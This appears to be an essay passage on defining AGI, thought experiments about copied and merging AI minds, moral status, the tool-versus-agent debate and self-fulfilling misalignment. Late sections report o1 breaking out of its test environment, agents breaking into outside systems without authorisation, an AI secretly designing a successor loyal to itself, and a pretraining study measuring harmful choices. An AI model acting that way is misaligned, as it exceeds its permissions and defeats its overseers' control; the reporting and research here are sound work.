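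Equal weights make scores easy to compare, but choosing them means judging the abilities equally important. A system that can't form long-term memories loses the same ten points as one that can't process sound. An employer with a months-long project would probably care more about memory, and one running a telephone helpline might care more about sound.

The word "AGI" caused trouble again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026), Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve, when run with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was, according to an article in the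 Spanish newspaper Expansión titled *AGI has arrived*.

Without the word "AGI", the dispute becomes several questions that people can investigate separately:

- How well does Astra handle unfamiliar environments, and does the software around it count as part of the system?
- Does it outperform people at most paid work, with little supervision?
- Does it match an educated adult in each of the ten abilities?

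Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another without contradiction. The question about the surrounding software is partly a matter of definition. The higher score may be more relevant to a company that will always use Astra with OpenAI's software, while a researcher comparing models under equal conditions should use the lower one.

Differences in definition also affect forecasts. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 as the expected date for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answer was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The institute and Metaculus drew on different forecasters,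 so the definition can't explain the whole gap. But a newspaper that reported all three dates as forecasts of "AGI" would make the disagreement look larger than it is.

Replacing a name with a definition doesn't remove every disagreement. People who use the same definition of paid work can still disagree about whether an AI system's success on short tests predicts reliable work over several months. That disagreement is about evidence, and they could settle it by giving the system longer jobs.

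Sometimes people can't drop the word because a contract depends on it. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A panel that defined AGI by the ten abilities could reject a system that a panel using the definition in OpenAI's charter would accept, and neither would have made a factual mistake. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by naming the property that worries them. For example, a law could require extra safety tests for any system that can copy itself to outside computers without permission, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

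## Whether judgments about imagined AI minds can be trusted

An explicit definition of the merging system lists its properties, but it doesn't settle whether the system survives a merge or whether deleting a copy would be wrong. Philosophers usually approach such questions through thought experiments. They describe an imaginary case and consult their intuition about it, which is a judgment reached without conscious reasoning, such as "that is still the same individual" or "that would be wrong". They then use this judgment as evidence for or against a general theory.

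In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined the soul of a prince entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's memories with it. Many readers judge that the prince now has the cobbler's body, which supports the theory that people continue to exist wherever their memories do. Meier (2022), in *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, explains why philosophers need invented cases like this. In real life a person's body and mental life usually continue together, and in a persistent vegetative state the body continues alone. Nobody has seen a mental life continue without its body, so philosophers have to imagine it if they want to know which of the two matters for personal identity.

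In Derek Parfit's best-known case, a machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body, and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. Something similar happens routinely to computer programs, when an engineer moves one to a new computer and erases it from the old one. Decades of judgments about Parfit's traveller would therefore be very useful for thinking about AI, if they were reliable.

### Why the verdicts may be worthless

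The main argument against relying on them has five steps:

1. People learn words such as "person" and "same" from cases in which certain features occur together.
2. Imagined AI minds separate those features.
3. What people have learned therefore doesn't determine how the words apply to such minds.
4. If people reach a verdict anyway, it comes from something else, such as the way someone told the story.
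5. A verdict that comes from the way someone told the story is not evidence about the question.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the underlying problem in 1945. He asked whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would still be a cat. Nothing we learned about cats prepares us to answer. Waismann called this feature of words "open texture" and distinguished it from ordinary vagueness. We can make "heap" less vague by requiring a hundred grains, but no list of rules covers every unforeseen case.

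W. V. O. Quine applied a similar thought to personal identity. He complained that philosophers who ask what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented cases treat words as if they had a "logical force" beyond what people have needed them for. People have needed the words "same person" to collect debts, recognise friends and punish criminals, and none of these uses has required a rule for people who merge.

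Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that personal identity should be studied without thought experiments. She objected that they leave out background, and that without it we don't know what we are being asked to imagine. If people split like amoebas, for example, we would need to know how often they did it, whether they could prevent it, and what would happen to marriage.

Meier makes this objection more precise by comparing thought experiments with drug trials. A researcher who gives patients two new drugs at once can't tell which of them relieved the pain. Parfit's machine also changes several things at once. A traveller could delay the transmission for a hundred years and arrive no older, or parents could use the machine to become younger than their children. It also isn't clear what would count as dying, since a stored scan could produce the traveller again. Readers fill in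 these open details differently without noticing, and then disagree about the verdict.

Some of Meier's other criticisms matter less for AI. In another of Parfit's cases, a brain is divided and each half is put into a different body, but the lower part of the brain apparently can't be divided if both halves are to stay awake. Developers can copy a program without any such problem. Merging copies is harder, and a story in which they merge "with all their memories intact" assumes that this is possible, which is an engineering question.

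### What happens when researchers ask people

Edouard Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) supports the argument with a large review of experiments. One group of experiments uses a story in which the mathematician Gödel stole his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. A character called John has heard only that Gödel discovered the theorem, and participants decide whether John means the thief or Schmidt when he says "Gödel". In the original 2004 experiment, by Machery and three colleagues, American students were more likely than students in Hong Kong to say that he meant the thief.

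Other experiments change only how a case is presented. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but fewer approve of diverting it if they have just considered pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. Machery concludes that most of the tested cases produce unreliable judgments, that most other philosophical cases probably do too, and that philosophers should suspend judgment about a case unless they know it is an exception. He admits that the individual effects are rarely very large, but says they can combine.

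Bernard Williams had illustrated the same problem in 1970 with a thought experiment. Suppose a machine exchanges all the memories and character traits of two people, A and B. Most people think A and B have swapped bodies. Now suppose someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and that beforehand they will replace your memories with another person's. Hearing about the replacement probably makes you no less frightened. But this is the first story again, told to one of the two people. As Ninan (2021) explains, the version about other people supports the theory that memories matter, while the version about yourself supports the theory that the body does. Some philosophers conclude that such judgments are unreliable, and others ask whether there is any fact to be right about. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, Williams thought the fear was the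 stronger intuition and so favoured the body.

A verdict that changes with how a story is told is hardly evidence of what happened in it. Suppose 80% of people say "she survived" after hearing one version of a story, and 30% do after hearing another version of the same events. If she did survive, the two groups are right 55% of the time on average. If she didn't, they are right 45% of the time. Either way, tossing a coin would do about as well. If instead 80% say "she survived" after both versions, they are right 80% of the time if she did and 20% if she didn't, so a stable verdict can still be wrong.

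The experiments closest to the merging system are in *Putting your money where your self is*. Its 1,525 participants read about accidents that split one person into two, then divided compensation money or an inheritance between the two and said which was the original. Most based their judgments on memory, personality and other mental features, with some weight on the body and social relations. Many said that both were the original. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because if Ann and Beth are both the original, then Ann is Beth, although they can be in different cities.

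Perry (1972) accepted much the same conclusion about an imaginary man called Jones, whose two successors both remember his life. He thought that both had been Jones "and so were one another", but noted that other philosophers found it almost as clear that neither had been Jones. The participants may have meant something weaker than identity. *One—But Not the Same* points out that people can call two close friends "practically the same person", meaning only that they are alike. If participants meant that both successors carry on the original's life, they didn't contradict themselves, because two people can carry on one life.

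Knobe reads the experimental record differently from Machery. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe (2020) argues that people often feel drawn in two directions by a philosophical problem, and that these tensions are much the same across groups and situations. For example, many people think a careless driver deserves more blame if a child happens to be in the road, but also that luck can't affect how much blame someone deserves. Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call Knobe's account seriously mistaken. They count 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences. According to Stephen Downes, Knobe responds that many of these studies concern personality or styles of thinking instead of culture, age or gender. Knobe also argues, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical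 Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, that the main patterns hold even in studies where groups differ.

Both sides could be right about the data, since two groups can give different average answers and still respond to the same features of a story. But Knobe's view does little to help us judge the merging system. If people everywhere are drawn to the same two conflicting answers, their intuitions are stable but the question remains unanswered.

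### Strange cases with clear answers

The five-step argument still proves too much if it rules out every verdict about a strange case. A burglar who lowers someone else's grand piano from a hot-air balloon has done something highly unusual, but it is plainly theft. *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* makes this objection to Machery, who lists unusualness among the "disturbing" features that make judgments go wrong. The balloon doesn't make the case hard to judge, because everything that matters to theft is present as usual.

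Machery's more serious worry is about cases that separate features that normally go together, but even this separation doesn't always cause trouble. Suppose a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people say she doesn't know the time. Philosophers call stories like this, which separate well-founded true belief from knowledge, Gettier cases. Machery himself reports no apparent demographic differences in how people judge them. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* argues that sober versions produce reliable judgments and questions his generalization from the tested cases to philosophical cases as a whole.

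Machery replies that his claim allows exceptions and applies to cases with the features he considers disturbing. This defence is reasonable, and it counts against trusting judgments about the merging system, which has several of those features. The system is unusual, it separates memory, body and lasting aims, and the irrelevant details of its story are hard to keep apart from what matters. If the storyteller calls the copies "workers", for example, readers will probably think of them as workers.

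Tamar Gendler gives the best reason for using imaginary cases despite doubts about our judgments of them. In *Imaginary Exceptions* (1996), she argues that we need exceptional cases to avoid mistaking an accidental regularity for a deeper one. Every scientist on record has had a single body. Imagining one that runs as thousands of copies lets us ask whether keeping a promise requires a single body, or whether those who made promises have just always had one.

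One of her examples is Galileo's argument against the view that heavier things fall faster. On that view, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Anyone can check each step, which makes this kind of argument much safer than asking people how a strange case strikes them.

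Gendler (2002) also criticizes the verdicts on personal identity, in *Personal identity and thought-experiments*. She examines Parfit's case in which dividing one person's brain produces two people. Parfit argued that you would have as much reason to care about those two people as about your ordinary future self, although they can't both be you, and concluded that identity isn't what matters. Gendler accepts that such concern could be rational without identity in an exceptional case, but argues that identity might still explain why people care about their futures in ordinary cases. *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* objects that she mishandles the main example in an earlier version of her argument.

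Beck's *Transplant Thought-Experiments* defends brain-transplant thought experiments against Wilkes and Marya Schechtman, who claim that the stories seem to support psychological theories only because they lack detail. One can test that claim by adding the details and asking whether the stories still seem to support those theories. Wilkes's demand that a thought experiment obey the laws of nature also seems too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* notes that physicists learn a lot by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. They can calculate the answer instead of relying on intuition.

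Some principles we have learned apply to a mind even when features that usually occur together are separated in it. The weak step is therefore the claim that what we have learned never determines a verdict about such a mind. For example, if a being can suffer, torturing it for fun is wrong, however many bodies it has. But this principle doesn't help us determine whether the being can suffer.

### Questions that call for a decision

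Sometimes people keep disagreeing because there is nothing to discover. Parfit imagined a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover this, someone could know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether it is the same club. The members can decide, and they may have good reasons for their decision, such as settling who should pay the old club's debts.

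Two people might disagree in this way because they use a word for slightly different things. One means identity, and the other means a similar concept, identity*. Machery argues that it would be parochial for either to study only their own concept, since they haven't shown that it is the more useful one. For the merging system, this suggests asking which notion of sameness would serve the people who have to deal with it.

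Experience may also lead people to revise a concept. *The Reliability of Case Judgments* compares our first ideas about a category to a "starter concept" of fish that wrongly includes dolphins. Biologists could correct that concept by examining dolphins, but people who only think about imaginary cases have no such evidence to correct theirs. If AI systems that merge become common, their users may find that one way of counting them works much better than the rest.

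Some questions about identity seem unlike the one about the club. Someone about to enter Parfit's machine wants to know whether they will wake up on Mars, and a committee's decision would probably not reassure them. If the merging system has experiences, a similar question might arise about whether those experiences continue after a merge. Parfit thought the question can lack an answer even for humans. Many people find this impossible to believe, but their disbelief is also an intuition, formed in lives where nobody has ever divided or merged.

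### Rewording the merging system

Intuitions about the merging system are easier to assess if we describe the same events in different ways. At noon copy 12 stops running, and the system adds its findings to those of the other copies. We could say that copy 12 is switched off for ever after handing over its notes, or that it comes home and tells the others what it has seen. Most readers would probably call the first a death and the second a reunion, though nothing in the events supports one word over the other. Under both descriptions, a separate process ends and its findings continue, provided the merge keeps them.

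Judgments about promises are more reliable. Suppose copy 7 promises a hospital that the system won't publish patients' names, and the hospital then hands over its records. Copy 7 merges an hour later. It would be absurd for the merged system to publish the names on the grounds that copy 7 no longer exists. The hospital relied on the promise, and the system has the records because of it. This reasoning works whether we call the merged system the same individual, a successor or an organisation, as long as copy 7 had authority to make the promise.

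It doesn't help if copy 7 had no such authority, or if copies 7 and 8 each promised a different hospital the exclusive use of a new drug. Somebody has to set rules for these cases, perhaps by requiring copies to check a shared register before making a promise. The system also has no aim that outlasts its task, so if it promises to keep the names secret for ten years, its human owner or a separate program will have to make sure it does.

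Now suppose that copy 12 fakes an experiment before merging. Whether the merged system seems to deserve punishment depends on how we describe the copies. It seems to deserve it if we picture one culprit with thousands of hands, but not if we picture thousands of innocent colleagues and one cheat. The idea of deserving punishment assumes that we can pick out who did it, and after the merge we can't. Engineers would still have reasons to act that don't need this assumption. If copy 12 cheated because of a fault in the program that all copies share, they should correct the fault in every copy. If it cheated because of something it alone had learned, they should find out whether the merge passed this on.

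The counting problem is obvious in a vote. Suppose ten human researchers and the merging system, running as a thousand copies, choose their next project by majority. If each copy votes, the system has 1,000 of the 1,010 votes, or 99%. If the whole system gets one vote, it has 1 of 11, or 9%. Describing the copies as a thousand hard-working colleagues can make the second arrangement sound unjust, but even then, few people would accept that anyone may win a vote by creating a thousand colleagues the night before. That objection is based on the purpose of voting and applies equally to a human who could do this. It doesn't establish whether the system should have one vote or none.

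| Verdict | Survives rewording? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A copy dies when it merges | no | "switched off for ever" and "comes home" describe the same event |
| The merged system must keep a promise that a copy had authority to make | yes | someone relied on the promise, and the system benefited |
| The whole system deserves punishment for what one copy did | no | the answer changes with the number of culprits the story suggests |
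| Engineers should correct a shared fault in every copy | yes | every copy has the fault |
| Nobody may win a vote by creating voters the night before | yes | it would defeat the purpose of voting |
| The system should have exactly one vote | no | it depends on whether we picture one researcher or a thousand |

Nobody appears to have tested these wordings on readers, so the middle column is a prediction. The verdicts that seem to survive all have a reason that someone can state without the words "same individual".

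### What people might owe to unfamiliar beings

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defend the moral status of some possible AIs in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* with an argument that relies very little on intuitions about strange cases:

1. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
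2. Some possible AIs have no relevant difference from human beings.
3. Those AIs therefore deserve similar consideration to human beings.

Under this argument, anyone who wants to treat an AI worse than a human has to name a difference between them and explain why it matters. Being made of silicon and having a designer both seem to be poor candidates. The argument uses humans as its standard because almost everyone agrees that humans have rights, even though people disagree about what those rights are based on.

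The same choice limits what the argument can establish about the merging system, which differs from humans in almost every respect. A critic could point to its lack of lasting aims, for example. To know whether this matters, we would need a theory of what moral status rests on, which the argument was designed to avoid.

Schwitzgebel and Garza recognise that AI may produce minds so strange that human moral intuitions and theories break down. They propose two principles: developers should design an AI so that users react to it in a way that fits its real moral status, and they should avoid building AIs whose moral status is unclear. By the second principle, nobody should build the merging system until we know whether it can suffer. That would avoid both abusing a being that matters and making sacrifices for one that doesn't. But it could also mean giving up valuable research for a long time,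 since there is no agreed test for suffering.

McKeown argues in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* that debates about AI pay too much attention to consciousness and too little to the body. What a being can do in the world shapes its options, preferences and values, and so also what we might owe to it. Locking a person in a room is a serious harm because people need to move around and meet others. For an AI system whose copies can merge, confining one copy to one computer might not matter to it at all, whereas preventing it from merging might. This is a useful warning against copying a list of human rights, but it helps only if the system has interests.

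Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, thinks we should give at least some consideration to any being that might have moral status, including invertebrates and some AIs, and puts the number of such beings in the quintillions. With so many beings, it matters how we count them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the merging system's experiences matter as much as a human's, and it runs as 5,000 copies. Together, the copies count for 50 people on average if each is a separate being, but for only a hundredth of a person if they are all one being. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% multiplies either figure by 10, while counting the copies separately instead of as one being multiplies the total by 5,000.

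Recent papers differ on what to count as one AI individual. Arbel and colleagues count by shared goals, which suits a court that wants to deter harm but is less suited to questions about suffering, because two copies could have identical goals while only one was in pain. The law and ethics may therefore need different ways of counting. The philosopher David Chalmers asked in 2025 what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, and favoured something close to the single running conversation over the model as a whole. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, has pointed out that different data centres may handle successive steps of one conversation, so the impression of one lasting partner could be an illusion.

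### Anthropic on a new kind of entity

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its language model, Claude, describing the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution calls Claude a novel entity, one that can differ from humans, from the AIs of fiction and from earlier versions of itself. When Claude considers memory, continuity or experience, Anthropic wants it to explore what these concepts mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its case must mirror a human's. The constitution also treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, and says that people have to consider different conceptions of Claude's "self" before applying ideas such as death, consent and rights to it.

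This is sensible advice about carrying over properties from humans. Forgetting every conversation as soon as it ended would be a sign of serious illness in a person, but not in a system that normally starts each conversation afresh. But the advice doesn't solve Quine's problem. Claude can explore what "continuity" means for it only if the word already has a meaning when applied to Claude, and perhaps someone first has to decide what to use the word for.

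Claude's own judgment can't settle the matter either. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so if Claude calmly reports that the end of a conversation isn't like death, the report may reflect the constitution, the human writing Claude learned from, or something about Claude itself. Rewording the question could show whether the answer is stable, but training can make even a false answer stable.

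## Language models as a test of earlier predictions

We can't check intuitions about the merging system because it doesn't exist, but language models are a partial substitute. In 2012, a program that could converse on almost any subject and write working software was just as hypothetical, and people had already published predictions about advanced AI. We can compare those predictions with what happened and identify the method that produced each one. Apart from Hanson and Yudkowsky's forecasts about self-improvement, the most detailed case is a dispute over whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent.

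### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, in the post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. His example of software that is not an agent was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings, and Google Maps has no reason to trick them into taking a particular road.

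Karnofsky described the difference as two sets of instructions:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action would do best on some measure, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the steps, they can choose the tool's version of step 2. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate them, because practically all existing software ran as a tool or easily could. Even Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its top answers with a score for each. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

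This was a base-rate argument, with existing software as the reference class. Karnofsky also guessed, without high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. He noticed that the opposite view sometimes depended on a definition. People often referred him to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for an argument that advanced AI would have certain goals, but Omohundro had defined artificial intelligence in that paper as something that has goals and acts on them.

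Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about making agents safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This answer doesn't cover a company that builds agents because its customers prefer them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky was drawing on an unrepresentative sample of software. People notice the small part of software they interact with directly and overlook the rest. A computer moves data around in memory without asking for permission, a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. Both men reasoned from existing programs but reached opposite conclusions because they had different programs in mind.

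Yudkowsky's main argument relied on a causal model. He asked what a general planning tool would have to contain, and listed four components that nobody had explained how to build:

- one that understands what the user wants
- one that predicts the consequences of actions
- one that finds a good plan without checking every possible action
- one that explains the plan to the user

Explaining a program's recommendation is harder than it sounds. When a chess program recommends moving a pawn, its full reason may be a search through billions of sequences of moves. A program can also do harm through its answers alone. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

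In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky rejected a reader's slogan that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and he conceded that tools might be somewhat safer. But he thought the word "tool" made a difficult design problem sound easy.

Another commenter, a system administrator, described how tools become agents in ordinary office work. He would write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to do this safely through long experience and many errors, but he still ran into surprises. One person's working habits are a tiny reference class, but they were a better guide to what later happened to language models than Google Maps was.

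### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four types of advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 15* and *Superintelligence 16*, summarise and discuss these types. The last column of the table adds a modern comparison.

| Type | What it does | Nearest case among language models |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | A chatbot with no access to other software |
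| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | An agent that fixes a fault in a program and stops |
| Sovereign | Pursues objectives on its own, possibly over a long time | An agent that someone leaves running with a standing goal |
| Tool | Does its job without having been designed to pursue goals | A model that has only learned to predict text |

The merging system is a genie by these definitions, but giving it a task that never ends would make it a sovereign without any change to its program. Bostrom thought only a fine line separated genies from sovereigns.

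He also observed that each type can more or less imitate the others. For example, a user can ask an oracle what to do next, do it, report the result and ask again. Together, the user and the oracle behave like a genie, and a simple program can take over the user's part. This observation follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on the system's design.

Bostrom doubted that a powerful tool would remain harmless, because a strong enough search for solutions behaves much like a goal. *Superintelligence 16* questions this. A program could describe the main consequences of a user's plan and choose its words for accuracy, without regard to their effect on the world. It would have to search a vast number of possible descriptions for a good one, but it wouldn't be steering anyone. *Superintelligence 16* still predicts pressure to replace tools with agents, since people may be slow and scarce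 compared with AI.

One member of the reading group asked why people imagined advanced AI as "like humans, only more so" instead of "like software, only more so". Neither phrase fits the language models that followed, because they talk much as people do but, like other software, can be copied by anyone with the files.

### Why people might turn tools into agents

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more intelligent than tools and more successful commercially.

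The commercial argument is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination. Human approval also takes time, which is a serious disadvantage in high-speed trading. Human checks can also make the outcome worse. In "advanced chess", people once played better than their computers alone by choosing among the moves the computers suggested. But from about 2007, according to Gwern, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

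Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system can learn more if it can act, because it can choose which examples to study, run experiments and spend longer on difficult questions. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can do whatever a tool can by taking no action except answering. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, whereas most people who preferred tools did so for safety.

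### From chatbots to agents

The chat models of 2022 to 2024 seemed to support Karnofsky's prediction, because people asked a question, read the answer and decided what to do with it. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* says that language models used this way are very useful and largely harmless, and that agents are the dangerous kind of AI. It says people will probably build agents anyway, because "ML researchers love making things".

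Karnofsky had hoped that tools would be safe because the software would show users its options, scores and reasoning. A chatbot waits for the user, as Google Maps does, but the user can't inspect how it chose an answer. It computes the answer from billions of learned numbers, and when a user asks for its reasons, it produces more text in the same way.

Developers found it fairly easy to turn these models into agents. They write a program that prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step by running code or opening a web page, adds the result to the prompt, and repeats the process. Karnofsky had relied on programmers being able to replace "carry out the action" with "show the action", but they can also make the reverse change.

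In 2025 and 2026 companies were offering agents that could write software or, like Kimi K2.5, direct many other agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this, much as Gwern would have, by saying that users want agents, which gives companies a business reason to build them. It also claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This shows that a model can take a step nobody asked for, but a single incident can't establish a general effect of training. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

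Gwern's argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing their own data or acting on anything. Gwern later added that GPT-3 could imitate agents very well even though it had learned only by prediction. This is a good observation, but the model resembles an agent because agents wrote its training text, which is not the reason he first gave. Companies have since trained models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is closer to what Gwern had in mind.

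Karnofsky's claim that a tool would be possible and useful has held up, since people still use chatbots as tools. His "default picture" described the early products fairly well but not what companies built next. The same model can now be a tool for someone who asks it about a contract and an agent for someone who connects it to an email account, so whether it is a tool or an agent depends partly on the software around it.

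### The logical machine that can't follow a conversation

Another common expectation was that AI would be logical but poor at language and human values. This matches the literal-minded robots in films, but extrapolating from real computers led to the same expectation. For decades, they had been excellent at arithmetic, strong at chess and hopeless at conversation.

The prediction about language was wrong. Language models became good at tone, indirect requests and informal speech while they still made mistakes in arithmetic and in counting letters. The prediction relied on a base rate from programs whose instructions people had written by hand. Nobody could write down all the rules of conversation, but a model that learns from conversations doesn't need them written down.

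Predictions about human values need more careful treatment, because an AI might understand what people value without acting on it. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 15* thought it farfetched to expect even a benevolent AI to work out what would make people happy, since human desires are so complex and changeable. Yudkowsky's list of unexplained components had included understanding what the user wants. Language models now do this in many everyday cases, although nobody can fully explain how.

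Some researchers rely on this ability to write their tests. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study described below, Tice, Radmard and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions about how an AI should behave. Each question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one, so Claude had to know which was which. But the models that took the test often chose the harmful action. The old prediction was therefore wrong about what AI would understand, at least in familiar situations. It did not cover the separate worry that an AI might understand people's values and disregard them.

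### Abilities in an unfamiliar order

Many writers expected AI to progress from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then beyond it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes two influential versions of this prediction. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become steadily less narrow as it acquired human-like flexibility. In 2014 Bostrom described a machine that starts far below the human level, comes to roughly match one person, and later equals all of humanity combined.

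The ladder is based on how abilities go together in people, and so is the assumption that anything able to write a proof can count letters. Neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom said that machines would acquire skills in the order children do, and Bostrom pointed out that calculators and chess programs already beat people at particular tasks. Kurzweil was right that AI would become less narrow, but language models did not go through a stage where their abilities resembled an ordinary adult's.

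Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and contrast it with "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill in some areas with errors that few people would make. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who had described chatbots as "savant systems" for a similar reason. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but both animals, unlike a language model, have to find food and move around in the natural world. A system that behaves as people do can still be strange internally if it produces that behaviour by other means.

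GPT-6 Astra is a good example of strange intelligence. In September 2026 it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that hardly anyone could solve, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But it scored only 62.7% with the standard software on the ARC-AGI-3 environments, which people can solve completely.

Is Astra more intelligent than an ordinary adult? Suppose the adult would score 0% on the mathematics and 100% on the environments, and let w be the weight we give to mathematics. Astra's combined score is higher if

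97.6w + 62.7(1 − w) > 100(1 − w)

which is true whenever w is above about 28%. Someone who thinks that mathematics deserves half the weight will rank Astra first, and someone who gives it a fifth will rank the adult first. If we use Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's own features instead, it comes first once mathematics has a weight of just over 0.1%.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this kind of problem to argue against any single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. There are very many of both, and there is no neutral way to list and weight them. Legg and Hutter's formula supplies weights, but they depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Taking humans as the standard also seems arbitrary, since we can't calculate a hundred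 digits of pi in our heads or find our way by sensing electric fields in water.

One test result is weak evidence about a system's other abilities. A person's high IQ score may be evidence of other abilities because, among people, the skills the test measures tend to go with others. We can't assume the same of a language model. A bizarre mistake is equally weak evidence. Researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify a picture by altering it in ways no human would notice, and critics have taken this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack intelligence. They cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see.

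Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that a single scale loses less information when abilities rise and fall together. If nearly every new model beat the last one on nearly every test, one number would be a useful summary, even though the choice of weights would still be arbitrary. They also predict that people will keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different architectures. This prediction goes beyond their argument, because a system can be much better at mathematics than at exploring unfamiliar environments and still be better than people at both.

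### When predictions become training data

Forecasts about AI could affect what they predict, unlike forecasts of a comet's path. Language models learn from text that includes research papers on deceptive AI and film scripts about murderous computers. A model trained to act as "an AI assistant" might learn from these texts how AI assistants are supposed to behave, so predicting that AI will deceive people could make deception more likely. The researcher Alex Turner has called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

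Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion learned numbers, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One learned from ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed most texts about AI, along with fiction about sinister non-human minds, and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. The last two learned from ordinary data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well in dangerous situations. The invented documents included mock news articles, research papers and science fiction.

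The models then answered the questions that Claude had written. One question was based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which an AI designs its successor to be loyal to itself. It put the model in that AI's position and asked whether to build a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so that they could see whether any effect extended to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

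| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

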